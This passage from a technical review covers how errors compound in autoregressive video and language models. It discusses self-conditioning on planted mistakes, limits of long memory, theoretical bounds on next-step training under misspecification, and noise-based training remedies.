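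Generators designed for longer memory also tend to do well. *Context Forcing* (2026) describes one that can use more than 20 seconds of history and produces more consistent one-minute videos than the systems it was compared with. This is weaker evidence about the effect of memory, because the systems also differ in how they were trained.

Keeping the full history doesn't stop every kind of drift. In *Recast the Past* (2026), a model trained on long videos with their full history kept the subject and background stable, but small changes in colour still accumulated from one chunk to the next until the scene became much too dark.

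## When does a longer memory make things worse?

A longer memory keeps more of a model's mistakes in its context, along with everything else. In the video experiments above, the older frames were useful because they came from before the drift. When a longer window adds mostly the model's own faulty output, a shorter one can work better. The clearest evidence comes from language models doing very simple arithmetic.

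### A running sum with planted mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running sum and reply with the new total. If the user named "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64) in turn, the right answers were 88, 57 and −7. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

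The scoring compares each answer with the model's own previous one. A model that answers 58 instead of 57 is wrong at that turn, but if it then outputs −6, it gets credit for subtracting 64 correctly. One mistake therefore doesn't lower the later scores by itself, and accuracy per turn would stay level if old mistakes had no further effect. It fell steadily over the conversation, even though all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers or adding pairs of them when they didn't have to keep a total.

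A long history might be harder to use whatever it contains, or the mistakes in it might lead to new ones. To separate these two likely explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Every condition had the same number of turns, so length can't explain any difference between them. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length does some harm. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

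Larger models kept a correct total for more turns, but self-conditioning grew with model size. It also appeared in some of the largest models of the time when they answered without reasoning first. The task may exaggerate the effect, because the model repeats the same action at every turn, which gives it an unusually clear pattern to follow. Sinha and colleagues leave open whether the effect is as strong when an agent does something different at each step.

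### Why would a good predictor repeat mistakes?

Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on next-word prediction is the cause, because text with many mistakes usually continues with more.

Suppose 90% of the ledgers in the training data come from careful bookkeepers, who get 1% of lines wrong, and 10% come from careless ones, who get 20% wrong. A model that has learned these proportions exactly gives the first line of a new ledger a 2.9% chance of being wrong. After ten correct lines, the bookkeeper is probably careful, and the chance of an error on the next line is 1.2%. After ten lines with two mistakes, the bookkeeper is probably careless, and the chance is 18%. Both probabilities are correct if a person wrote the ledger.

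These shifts alone don't make generation worse on average. If the model matched the training distribution exactly, 10% of its ledgers would be careless, as in the training data, and the average error rate would stay at 2.9%. But a real model also makes mistakes of its own, such as misreading a dictionary entry. Each one looks like the work of a careless bookkeeper and shifts the model's later predictions towards carelessness. This could explain why size doesn't help, since a larger model makes fewer of these mistakes but is also better at picking up the pattern in its context. The injection experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it directly.

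*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) had already described a related effect within single answers. The researchers built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one false claim. When the models were tested separately on whether they could spot these mistakes, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own and GPT-4 recognized 87%. The models therefore seem to have made many of the false claims because the claims had to fit an answer already given. This differs slightly from self-conditioning, because each false claim supports one particular mistake. In the running sum, a wrong total at turn 40 gives the model no reason to misread a different word at turn 100, unless it is imitating the general level of accuracy in the history.

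### Errors or mere length?

Shortening a conversation removes both mistakes and text, so an improvement doesn't show which of the two caused the harm. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this with five models and six kinds of task, in conversations where the user reveals the instructions piece by piece. They took finished conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. In 264 of the conversations, they also repeated the word until it was as long as the original reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, the short replacement raised the average score by 0.069 and the long one by 0.068. The harm here came from the content of the old replies, and their length made hardly any difference.

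Across all 2,973 conversations, deleting the content of the replies in this way raised the average score by less, from 0.550 to 0.577, and the effect depended on the task. Scores rose by 0.22 for choosing the right function calls but fell by 0.13 for programming, presumably because later requests build on code the model has already written. Among tasks graded as right or wrong, deletion turned 51% of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures. Some of the failed tasks would have succeeded anyway, since a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck. But in a check on 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, deletion did much better than simply trying again.

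Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. The replacement made no difference at 58% of the positions, helped at 32% and hurt at 11%. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation barely predicted whether removing it would help, so a rule that discards the oldest replies would often discard the wrong ones.

A planted mistake can also persist without causing any new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records, one per message. Each reply had to include the number of records so far, so the model only needed to add 1 to its previous count. It never got this wrong in 20 runs. Serval then changed one count to 10 more than the true value, at about step 100 of each run. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number, so every later count was wrong. The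 scoring used by Sinha and colleagues would still mark those later steps correct, because each count is one more than the last. When Serval put the true count before each new message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

Mistakes can also begin when the history contains none. Adding a block of irrelevant text before each message made the prompt about 14% longer and led the model to lose count in all 20 runs. The model also had to flag repeated records in the ledger, and it made more errors at this late in a run. In most of these errors, it either missed a repeat of a record from 150 or more steps earlier or flagged a new record as a repeat. The error rate still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistakes of any kind, although that left just five late errors on each of two machines. Long histories therefore seem to cause some errors by themselves, and the model then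 preserves them.

### Does thinking first protect a model?

In the running-sum experiments, thinking models resisted self-conditioning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, trains these models to write out their reasoning before they answer. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all the answers in their history were wrong as when they were all correct.

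Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may make a model aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or the model may work on each turn afresh, because the program deletes its reasoning from earlier turns. The reasoning they inspected didn't refer back to those turns. Ordinary models told to think step by step still self-conditioned. When the history showed only answers, the Gemma 3 models stopped reasoning and gave only answers too, despite the instruction. Self-conditioning remained even when the researchers added reasoning with planted errors to the history.

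Later work suggests that thinking doesn't always protect a model. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked models a question after a history in which the same question had been given the same wrong answer several times. On 43 problems about shapes, this lowered accuracy by an average of 37% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three did worse, including Gemini, which could use up to 2,048 tokens for thinking. The wrong answers were often arbitrary, because the researchers planted a random number when a model always solved a problem correctly on its own.

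Unlike the running sum, which asks about a new word each turn, this test lets the model reuse an old wrong answer, and the model becomes more likely to do so the more often that answer is repeated in the history. On difficult science questions with four options, a model that ignored the history would pick the planted answer in roughly a third of its errors. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model picked it in 70% of its errors after two repetitions, 90% after five and 99% after ten. This feedback resembles the sentence loops that Xu and colleagues studied, and it can start without a mistake. Gemini gave about 49 different replies in 50 attempts at ordinary user questions, but only about 8 once the history contained one of its own replies five times.

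Reasoning is a long rollout, so mistakes can persist inside it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests this by taking step-by-step solutions that reached the right answer, corrupting one step, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue. The model reached the right answer without acknowledging the error in 45% of cases, corrected the error in 27%, and reached a wrong answer in 28%. A language model classified these outcomes, while a simpler set of rules classed 43% as wrong. *FoE* (2026) describes wrong steps in the reasoning of thinking models as the roots of trees of errors. Correcting a later error while leaving its root in the context usually fails, because the root keeps producing new errors, but correcting the root stops most of the growth.

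Asking a model to check its history doesn't reliably fix the problem either. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their last total at each turn and, if necessary, add up the whole list again. This helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context window sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

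### A shorter window for the running sum

If old mistakes cause new ones, removing them from the context should help. Sinha and colleagues tried this with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model by keeping only the most recent turns. The fewer turns they kept, the longer the model stayed accurate.

This is compatible with the case for a long memory, because each new total in the running sum depends only on the last total and the new word. Everything older is useless for the task and may contain mistakes. Sinha and colleagues note that the method would fail on a task that refers back to arbitrary earlier results. The same dilemma comes up when an agent retries a failed action. *Feedback That Backfires*, a 2026 paper on small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, notes that clearing the context removes the bad example but also the information about what went wrong.

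Sinha and colleagues say only that the window kept the most recent turns, but the opening prompt must also have stayed in context, because it contained the dictionary the model needed to look up words. The prompt also contained worked examples, which in the version they print include six correct answers. Those six would be 6% of all the answers in context with 100 past turns in the window, and 55% with five.

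### How much of the context is clean?

An invented example shows how much this share can matter. A model's context contains 10 permanent clean items, such as worked answers in a prompt, and the model's last k outputs. At each step the model slips with probability 0.01. Otherwise it copies the standard of its context, so its chance of error equals the share of items in view that are wrong. If e is its long-run error rate, an average of ke of the k + 10 items are wrong, and therefore

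e = 0.01 + 0.99 × ke/(k + 10)

Solving for e gives:

| Outputs in view (k) | Clean items as a share of the context | Long-run error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2% |
| 90 | 10% | 9% |
| 990 | 1% | 50% |

The model's one-step error is 1% in every row, because a fully correct history gives it nothing bad to copy. Only the window differs. If a is the clean share, the solution is

e = 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99a)

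This has the same form as ε/(ε + r), the share of bad steps in the two-state chain, with the clean share in place of the recovery rate. A window of 990 outputs does no harm if the context also holds 990 clean items, because the error rate is then 2% again. With no clean items, every output is eventually wrong, whatever the window's length.

A long window also delays the rise in errors. With k = 990, the error rate is only about 5% after 1,000 steps, lower than with k = 90, and takes tens of thousands of steps to approach 50%. In a short test, k = 990 would therefore look better than k = 90, even though it does worst in the end.

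In the earlier example with levels, averaging the whole history kept drift small even when the 100 real values made up only 1% of it, because deviations in both directions cancelled out. Here, every slip adds to the share of wrong items and nothing cancels it. A long memory therefore protects well against random deviations, but it can preserve and build up errors that all go in one direction. Colour shifts in video seem to be errors of this one-directional kind, since the channels of the compressed video tended to move the same way in different rollouts.

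The example also fits the finding of Jing and colleagues that videos drift more when recent frames replace the opening ones, which are the cleanest. However, the example leaves out what a model loses by forgetting. Shrinking k to zero would give the lowest error rate, which makes sense almost only for a model that needs nothing from its past.

### Forgetting and drifting in video

Video generators can't avoid this conflict, because a character or a room has to look the same when it comes back into view. In *Packing Input Frame Context in Next-Frame Prediction Models for Video Generation*, Zhang and Agrawala (2025) describe it as a dilemma between forgetting and drifting. A better memory keeps the video consistent, so the model makes fewer errors, but it also retains the errors that do occur and passes them on faster. Hiding or blurring the history interrupts the spread of errors but also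 weakens the memory. Zhang and Agrawala argue this from how such systems behave and cite earlier work that came to a similar view, but they don't measure the trade-off.

Their own system, FramePack, makes a long memory cheap by giving older frames less space. An ordinary frame takes up about 1,560 tokens. If the newest frame gets all of them, the one before it half, the one before that a quarter and so on, the total is

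1,560 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 3,120

so the history never takes up more space than two full frames, however long the video is. The price is detail. A frame ten places before the newest gets 1/1,024 of the full space, or one or two tokens. This scheme also gives the most space to the newest frames, which have had the most time to drift. In some versions the opening frame keeps its full size, which helps when the user has supplied it as a picture. Compression does nothing to stop errors from spreading, and for that Zhang and Agrawala change the order in which the model generates frames.

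*Recast the Past*, which reported the slowly darkening scenes described above, presents a system called ReCam that tries to keep the whole history without its errors. It treats three parts of the history differently:

- The first frame stays in view, unaltered, as a clean reference.
- Older frames become memory tokens, each covering 32 times as much of the video as an ordinary token. A memory token packs 2,048 numbers into a representation with room for 5,120, so the model isn't forced to discard detail as it is in FramePack.
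- The most recent frame, which shows the model how things are moving, appears under noise.

The noise works because ReCam is a diffusion model, which starts each new chunk as pure noise and cleans it up in 40 steps. The recent frame also starts as pure noise and clears slightly faster than the chunk. Halfway through, it is still two parts noise to one part picture, and it becomes fully clear only at the end. By then the model has probably settled the overall colour and brightness of the new frames, so it has had little chance to copy a shift in either from the recent frame. The older generated frames have no noise added, so their errors can still influence the model.

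One of the tests shows what a full memory adds to a clean first frame. The researchers gave several generators the same 64 video histories, in which a person or other subject leaves the picture for at least five seconds, and had them generate its return. In half of the histories the subject was visible in the first frame. In the other half it appeared only later. The table shows how well the clothes matched, with higher scores being better:

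| Generator | What it keeps | Subject in the first frame | Subject not in the first frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| FramePack-F1 | First frame and recent frames | 3.95 | 1.25 |
| LingBot-World-Fast | Whole history, uncompressed | 3.03 | 3.04 |
| ReCam | Whole history, packed | 4.50 | 3.57 |

FramePack-F1, a version of FramePack, did well when the subject appeared in the first frame, and it even did better than ReCam on those subjects' faces. A clean reference frame protects only the content it shows, so the model had no reference for subjects that appeared only later. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the generators also differ in size and training. It also gives little evidence about errors that build up over a long rollout, because the histories were supplied.

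ReCam's overall quality score in 30-second videos was only slightly higher than FramePack's (80.1 versus 79.5). On one measure of whether a scene stayed the same when the video returned to it, HY-WorldPlay scored 0.90, ReCam scored 0.65, and two systems that keep the whole history uncompressed scored 0.45 and 0.59. HY-WorldPlay looks up the earlier frames whose view overlaps with the current one, so choosing the relevant part of the past can work better than keeping all of it, at least when the camera's position shows which part is relevant. ReCam's picture sometimes got worse on the second or third return to the same place. The researchers suspect a shortage of training videos with such returns, but each visit also adds more generated frames to the memory used for the next.

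## Is next-step training itself to blame?

Teacher forcing trains a model on one prediction at a time, but the losses on those predictions add up to the log loss of the whole sequence. A model that reached the lowest possible loss would therefore have no errors to compound.

Since rollouts do drift, training must fall short of this perfect fit. The model may have seen too little data, or no setting of its parameters may match the true distribution. Training may also stop at a poor setting when a better one exists. Whether errors grow with length depends on which of these is the problem, and on how one measures the error.

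### Comparing whole sequences

A small loss per step can hide a large difference between complete sequences. The model that Braverman and colleagues described, which sometimes switches permanently to random words, loses only 0.001 nats per word. Theorists therefore often compare the distributions of complete sequences, using the squared Hellinger distance:

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

P(x) is the true probability of the sequence x, Q(x) is the probability that the model generates it, and the sum covers all possible sequences. D² is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no sequence in common. For example, if two sequences each have a true probability of 0.5 and the model generates them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, then D² is about 0.01 and D is about 0.1.

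D limits how much worse the model's output can be than real data. Under any rule that scores sequences from 0 to 1, the model's average score is at most D below the average for real sequences. When only one output is correct and the model has a small probability p of failing to produce it, D² is approximately p.

A failure that occurs in one output out of 10,000 adds at most 0.0002 to D², however bad it is. Log loss has no such limit. If the model gives a real sequence a very low probability at each of its T steps, the loss includes T large penalties.

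### When the model can fit the data

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that errors over whole sequences need not grow with length if the model is able to match the true distribution. In the simplest version, the model has N possible settings, one of which is exactly right, and training picks the setting with the lowest log loss on n real sequences. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

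D² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ)/n

The sequence length T doesn't appear in the bound. With a million settings, 10,000 training sequences and δ = 0.01, D² is at most 0.0037 and D at most 0.061, whether the sequences have 10 steps or 10,000. Neural networks have continuous parameters rather than a finite list of settings, but similar bounds hold with another measure of the model's complexity in place of ln N.

Length cancels out because longer training sequences also contain more data. Suppose a model learns the bias of a coin from n sequences of T tosses each. It sees nT tosses, so its extra log loss is about 1/(2nT) nats per toss, or 1/(2n) for a whole sequence. With 100 training sequences, the extra loss per sequence is about 0.005 nats for any T.

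If every position in the sequence has its own coin, the model has only n tosses from which to learn each coin's bias, and the extra loss is T/(2n), or 5 nats for T = 1,000 and n = 100. The theorem therefore also requires that the model use the same parameters at every step, or at least that its complexity not grow with T. Recurrent networks and transformers share parameters across steps.

This doesn't contradict the quadratic bound T²ε, which takes the model's one-step error as given, because Foster and colleagues ask how small that error becomes after training on sequences of the relevant length. For an expert who always acts the same way in a given situation, their proof also avoids adding up errors step by step. The model's run and the expert's run are identical until they first disagree, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whichever is in control. Training on the expert's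 runs makes this probability small.

The guarantee holds even if the model never recovers from a mistake. After its first disagreement with the expert, the model may do as badly as possible, but it can lose no more than the total score available. If each step is worth one point, the expected loss grows at most in proportion to the sequence length T. When the expert acts partly at random, as people do when they write, the worst-case guarantee improves more slowly with data, so halving the loss can take four times as many sequences.

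Foster and colleagues also proved that letting the learner query the expert during training cannot improve the worst-case guarantee under these conditions. Querying could still help on particular problems, or when the model can't match the expert.

### Four tests with longer sequences

The researchers tested the theory by training networks to copy other networks, called experts. Each copy started from random weights but had the same architecture as its expert, so a perfect match was possible. They kept the number of training runs fixed, varied the length of each run, and scaled the scores so that the maximum didn't depend on length.

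In a simulated walking task, the gap between the copy and the expert stayed roughly the same as runs grew from 50 to 500 steps. In the Atari game *Beamrider*, the gap shrank slightly. The researchers suspect this was because a 500-step run contains ten times as many examples as a 50-step run. In a third task, where a car had to avoid obstacles on the way to a goal, the gap grew slightly with distance.

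The language task gave the least favourable result. A small transformer had to complete a string of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. An output scored 1 if it was valid and 0 otherwise. With the same number of training examples, the copy fell further behind the expert as the completions got longer.

Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, because longer completions require a more complex expert. As a rough measure of complexity, they multiplied the sizes of the expert's weight matrices. The logarithm of this product rose with length, more for the brackets than for the car. This explanation is consistent with the theorem, but the measure is indirect. The experiment also shows that sharing parameters doesn't by itself make error independent of length, since the function may become harder to learn.

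### When no setting is right

The guarantee changes under misspecification, when no setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution. Even with unlimited data, some error then remains. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, ask how close training comes to the best available setting. If that setting has a squared Hellinger distance of OPT from the truth, they look for the smallest factor C such that

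D² ≤ C × OPT + an error that vanishes with more data

For ordinary next-step training, C can grow in proportion to T. A simplified version of one of their examples shows why. Suppose the right output is a string of 100 a's after most prompts, but 100 b's after a rare type that makes up 0.1% of prompts. Training has to choose between two models:

- Model A is perfect except on the rare prompts, where it chooses between a and b at random at every step.
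- Model B is perfect on the rare prompts, but on another type, which makes up 7% of prompts, it wrongly begins with b one time in five.

Model A gives a wrong output for 0.1% of prompts and model B for 1.4%. A's log loss on a rare prompt is 100 × 0.69 = 69 nats, which averages to 0.069 nats over all prompts. B's mistake adds only 0.22 nats on 7% of prompts, or 0.016 on average. Minimizing log loss therefore leads to model B, even though it fails 14 times as often. Doubling the output length would double A's loss but barely change its failure rate, because A already fails on practically every rare prompt.

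A method called the ρ-estimator keeps C constant. It compares the probabilities Q and R that a candidate and a rival model give to each complete training sequence, and averages

(√R − √Q)/(√R + √Q)

over the training data. It then chooses the candidate whose worst result against any rival is lowest. Each sequence contributes a number between −1 and 1, so a rare sequence cannot dominate the average. In the example, the rare prompts add 0.001 to the case against A, while the prompts on which B sometimes fails add 0.004 to the case against B, so the method correctly prefers A.

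Comparing two models is easy, but the method has to find the strongest rival for each candidate it considers, and a neural network has an enormous number of possible settings to search. Rohatgi and colleagues show that even for simple linear models, no efficient algorithm can bring C down to a constant if a certain cryptographic problem is as hard as experts believe. For sequences built from two symbols, learning in blocks of K steps can reduce C to about T/K, but the computation required rises steeply with K.

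They also prove that any method that fits the model one position at a time can produce an error larger than the best available model's by a factor proportional to T, even with unlimited data. This result covers much more than log loss, but its practical importance is less clear. The proof uses separate parameters for each position, and the best available model's error is only 2^−T. For T = 100, that error would be negligible even if multiplied by 100.

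### A short window as misspecification

Rohatgi and colleagues give a model that sees too little of the past as a natural example of misspecification. A small language model trained to imitate a large one may also be misspecified, because its capacity is limited.

The earlier example of sequences with a fixed level shows how large the remaining error can be. The loss of a model that averaged the last ten values was only about 0.05 nats per step higher than that of a model that knew the level. Over 1,000 steps, this adds up to about 50 nats, and the rollouts drifted so far that nearly all of them were distinguishable from real sequences. More data wouldn't help, because the missing information lies outside the ten-value window.

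This case also shows a limit of the theory. Squared Hellinger distance cannot exceed 2, and over long sequences even the best short-window model may come close to that. The bound is then useless even before the distance is multiplied by T. The same may be true for large language models, because their small errors per token could make a long document clearly distinguishable from human writing. Rohatgi and colleagues question whether this way of measuring misspecification is meaningful for language model training.

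### How a rare context can spoil common ones

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give an example with a single shared parameter. Each sequence consists of T coin tosses. Ordinary sequences, which have probability 1 − 1/T, come from a fair coin. Rare sequences, which have probability 1/T, contain only heads. The model knows which type it is generating, but has only one parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. It gives heads a probability of

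σ(θ/√T) in ordinary sequences, and σ(θ) in rare ones

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). With θ = 0, both probabilities are one half, so the model is exactly right about ordinary sequences and wrong only about the rare ones. Raising θ improves the predictions for rare sequences, but makes heads slightly too likely in ordinary ones.

The table compares the two ends of the range for T = 10,000. The extra log loss is relative to perfect predictions and averaged over all sequences:

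| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads in ordinary sequences (truth: 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5025 |
| Probability of heads in rare sequences (truth: 1) | 0.5 | 0.731 |
| Extra log loss from ordinary sequences | 0 | 0.125 |
| Extra log loss from rare sequences | 0.693 | 0.313 |
| Total extra log loss | 0.693 | 0.438 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.0002 | 0.06 |

Log loss is lowest at θ = 1 because a rare sequence, which has probability 1/T, brings T = 10,000 penalties. These two factors cancel, so rare sequences affect training as much as if they were common.

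At θ = 1, an ordinary sequence contains 5,025 heads on average instead of 5,000. The standard deviation is about 50, so the count is off by half a standard deviation, and the generated and true distributions of ordinary sequences overlap by only about 80%. This error brings no useful improvement on the rare sequences, because the model still has practically no chance of generating 10,000 heads in a row. Overall, the squared Hellinger distance is about 300 times larger than at θ = 0, and this factor grows in proportion to T.

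The model's own output doesn't cause this, because each toss depends only on the type of sequence and θ, not on earlier tosses. Real and generated histories therefore lead to the same predictions. Unlimited data and perfect optimization wouldn't help. So an error can grow with length even without exposure bias.

Jiang and colleagues also found how much an efficient algorithm can improve on this for linear models that generate two symbols. Their algorithm gives less weight to training sequences that have an unusually large effect on the parameters. Its factor is at most proportional to √T (100 for T = 10,000), or to the number of parameters if that is smaller. In the coin example, which has one parameter, the algorithm would reduce the squared distance to the order of 1/T.

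They also proved that no efficient algorithm can do better than √T in general, assuming that efficient randomized algorithms can't solve every problem in the class NP. The limit applies to algorithms that must return a single setting of the original model. An algorithm allowed to return some other kind of generator might do better.

### A different measure of error

The result looks different in joint KL divergence, which is the average extra log loss over a complete sequence:

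KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The total in the coin table is this divergence. The goal of log-loss training is to minimize it, so with unlimited data, training reaches the best available setting by definition. By this measure, θ = 1 is better than θ = 0, and there is no factor of T.

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, worked out what happens with limited data. If the model never gives a real next step too low a probability compared with the truth, the factor on the best achievable error can be as close to 1 as one likes. The length appears instead in the error due to limited data. For models that share parameters across steps, the results compare as follows:

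| Measure | Factor on the best achievable error | Error due to limited data |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger distance | Proportional to T | Independent of T |
| Joint KL divergence | About 1 | Proportional to T |

The same difference between the two measures explains the right-hand column. A type of document that makes up 1/n of real text may well be missing from n training documents. If the model predicts such documents badly, they add at most 2/n to the squared Hellinger distance but can add roughly T/n to the KL divergence, because every step adds another penalty.

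Xu and colleagues conclude that the factor of T comes from the Hellinger measure and is not an inherent limit of autoregressive models. They prefer KL partly because more data can reduce the term that contains T. But even with a factor of 1, the error can still grow with sequence length. If the best short-window model loses 0.05 nats per step, its joint KL divergence is 50 nats after 1,000 steps and 500 after 10,000.

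Which measure is better depends on the purpose. KL is the natural choice for compressing data, because extra log loss directly increases the storage needed. Someone who wants most generated text to be good would prefer θ = 0 in the coin example, although its KL divergence is higher. KL can be infinite for a model that is almost always right, if the model gives zero probability to one rare real sequence.

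### Noise from the training process

A model can also behave erratically when it has enough data and can represent the expert exactly. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) found this in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, where they trained networks to copy experts in simulated walking and running tasks. The environment was predictable, and the training data consisted of 1,000 expert runs of 1,000 steps each.

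During training, the one-step error on held-out data fell smoothly, but the score on complete rollouts swung between good and bad, sometimes from one weight update to the next. The researchers then took a network that performed well and changed its weights by small amounts in two directions that training might have taken. The one-step error changed almost linearly, while the rollout score varied erratically between networks with nearly the same weights.

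Block and colleagues trace the swings to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method. SGD estimates each weight update from a small random batch of examples, so every update is noisy. This noise barely affects a single prediction, but a rollout can amplify it. In the earlier recursion with a stretching factor L of 1.01, an error of one millionth per step could grow to about 2 over 1,000 steps.

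The evidence for this explanation comes from 278 variations of the experiment. The swings continued even when the networks received new expert runs at every update, so a shortage of data wasn't the cause. Larger networks, transformers and standard ways of preventing overfitting didn't remove them either. Reducing the noise did help, whether through larger batches, smaller updates late in training, or averaging the weights over many updates.

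This seems at odds with the walking results of Foster and colleagues, but they varied the length of the runs and compared fully trained networks, while Block and colleagues followed the score from update to update. The theorem also assumes that training gets close to the lowest log loss. It allows for some shortfall, but this is the total over the whole sequence, so 0.001 nats per step becomes 1 nat over 1,000 steps.

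The loss function may matter too. In one training run on the walking task, Foster and colleagues found that log loss on held-out data closely tracked the rollout score. With squared error, some networks had nearly the same held-out loss but very different rollout scores. Training with either loss led to similar final performance. Block and colleagues also saw signs of the same amplification in language models, but they call that part of their work preliminary.

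### Exposure bias as a failure to generalize

Schmidt argued in 2019 that exposure bias is a lack of generalization, where generalization is measured by something other than likelihood. A model with enough capacity can match its training distribution under teacher forcing, so the remaining question is how it handles sequences it hasn't seen. Log loss on test data is a poor guide to that.

Suppose a model gives the same probability to a sensible sentence and a gibberish one, neither of which appears in the training or test data. Both use up probability that the model could have given to the test sentences, so they raise the test loss equally. A lower test loss therefore doesn't show that the model has learned to avoid gibberish.

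Schmidt concludes that many proposed remedies for exposure bias are forms of regularization, meaning they constrain a model so that it generalizes better. The papers proposing these remedies usually also report better log loss on test data, which fits this view but makes it hard to tell whether the remedies reduced exposure bias specifically. The coin example supports part of the argument, because training optimizes one measure and the user may care about another. But the problem in that example remains with unlimited data, so it isn't a failure to generalize in the usual sense.

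### Separating the causes

| Case | What the set-up rules out | What can still cause the error |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket task (Foster and colleagues) | A model unable to match the truth | A task that gets harder to learn with length |
| Two models (Rohatgi and colleagues) and coin tosses (Jiang and colleagues) | Too little data, poor optimization | Misspecification, combined with a loss that gives great weight to long, rare failures |
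| Model with a short window | Too little data, poor optimization | Information missing from the input |
| Walking and running tasks (Block and colleagues) | Too little data, a model unable to match the truth | Noise in the weight updates, amplified by the rollout |

Predicting one step at a time is therefore not enough to cause compounding. When the model can represent the true distribution and has enough data, next-step training with log loss works even for long sequences. If the model is misspecified, the choice of loss can do real harm, but a different loss cannot supply information the model doesn't receive.

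Several of these causes probably act together in large language models, and a fall in quality with length doesn't show which one is responsible. It doesn't establish exposure bias either, as the coin example shows. Detecting exposure bias requires comparing a model's predictions after real and generated histories, as He and colleagues did. Their smaller transformer was probably misspecified, yet its predictions were at most 3% worse after short histories of its own text than after real ones.

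## Which changes to training make generation more stable?

Teacher forcing does not train a model to continue after its own mistakes. One remedy is to also train on imperfect histories, made either by corrupting real ones or by letting the model generate its own. Each imperfect history then needs a target for the model to predict. The training sentence "I took a long walk" provides the target after "I took a long", but not after "I took a long of". Training methods differ as much in how they choose these targets as in how they produce the imperfect histories.

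### Adding noise to the history

The easiest method is to add random noise to a recorded history and keep the recorded next step as the target. *Factored Conditional Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Modeling Motion Style* (Taylor and Hinton, 2009) did this with models of ten walking styles. Each pose depended on the previous 12, or a fifth of a second of motion. Each measurement and the noise added to it had a standard deviation of 1, so noise made up half the variance in the history. A model with one hidden layer generated good motion in nine styles, and a model with two did so in all ten. The paper gives no reason for the noise and no results without it, so we don't know how much the noise helped.

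A model with a single number as input shows what noise does. Suppose it predicts the next value as a times the current one, and the values have variance 1. If training adds noise with variance σ² to the input, the coefficient with the lowest squared error becomes

a/(1 + σ²)

This coefficient is the stretching factor L from the earlier recursion. If ordinary training gives a coefficient of 1.01, errors grow during a rollout. Training with noise of standard deviation 0.2 lowers it to 1.01/1.04, or about 0.97, so errors shrink.

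Training with noise also shrinks real deviations from the average. If the true coefficient is 0.99, a value that starts away from the average should keep 61% of its deviation after 50 steps, but in the model trained with noise it keeps only 23%. Some of the motion models froze because their predictions faded towards an average in the same way. The result also fits Martinez and colleagues' finding that noise made the first predictions worse.

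Noise shrinks a model's coefficients less when the model sees a longer history. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, as in Taylor and Hinton's models, would halve the coefficient of a model with one input. A model that sees 12 nearly identical poses can average out most of the noise, and its coefficients add up to 92% of the original. Training with noise therefore makes a model rely less on the latest step alone, which may be why noise mattered so much for the *Doom* simulator.

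### Why random noise differs from real mistakes

Independent noise rarely produces the errors that build up in video. Each colour channel of an 832 by 480 pixel frame has about 400,000 values. If training adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each value, the channel's average typically moves by only 0.0003. An overall colour shift of 0.01 would be about 30 times larger, so training would practically never include one. A rollout can easily produce such a shift, even though it is hard to notice in any single pixel. About 95% of the harm from a degraded history repeats across noise seeds, which also suggests that training should include the model's characteristic errors.

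Some methods therefore collect those errors and replay them. *Stable Video Infinity* (2025) stores the differences between a model's predictions and real frames, then adds them to clean frames later in training. Another method, self-resampling, partly covers a real frame with noise and has the model restore it. The restored frame contains the model's own errors, but Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *OneFixer* that it also keeps content from the real frame. It can therefore look better than anything the model would generate unaided, which hides the errors that matter most.

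### Diffusion forcing

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, so it can also learn how far to trust a noisy history. Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Forcing*, train one as follows:

1. Take a recorded sequence and draw a separate noise level for each frame, anywhere from no noise to pure noise.
2. Add that much noise to each frame.
3. Train the model to identify the noise in every frame, given the frame, its noise level and the noisy frames before it.

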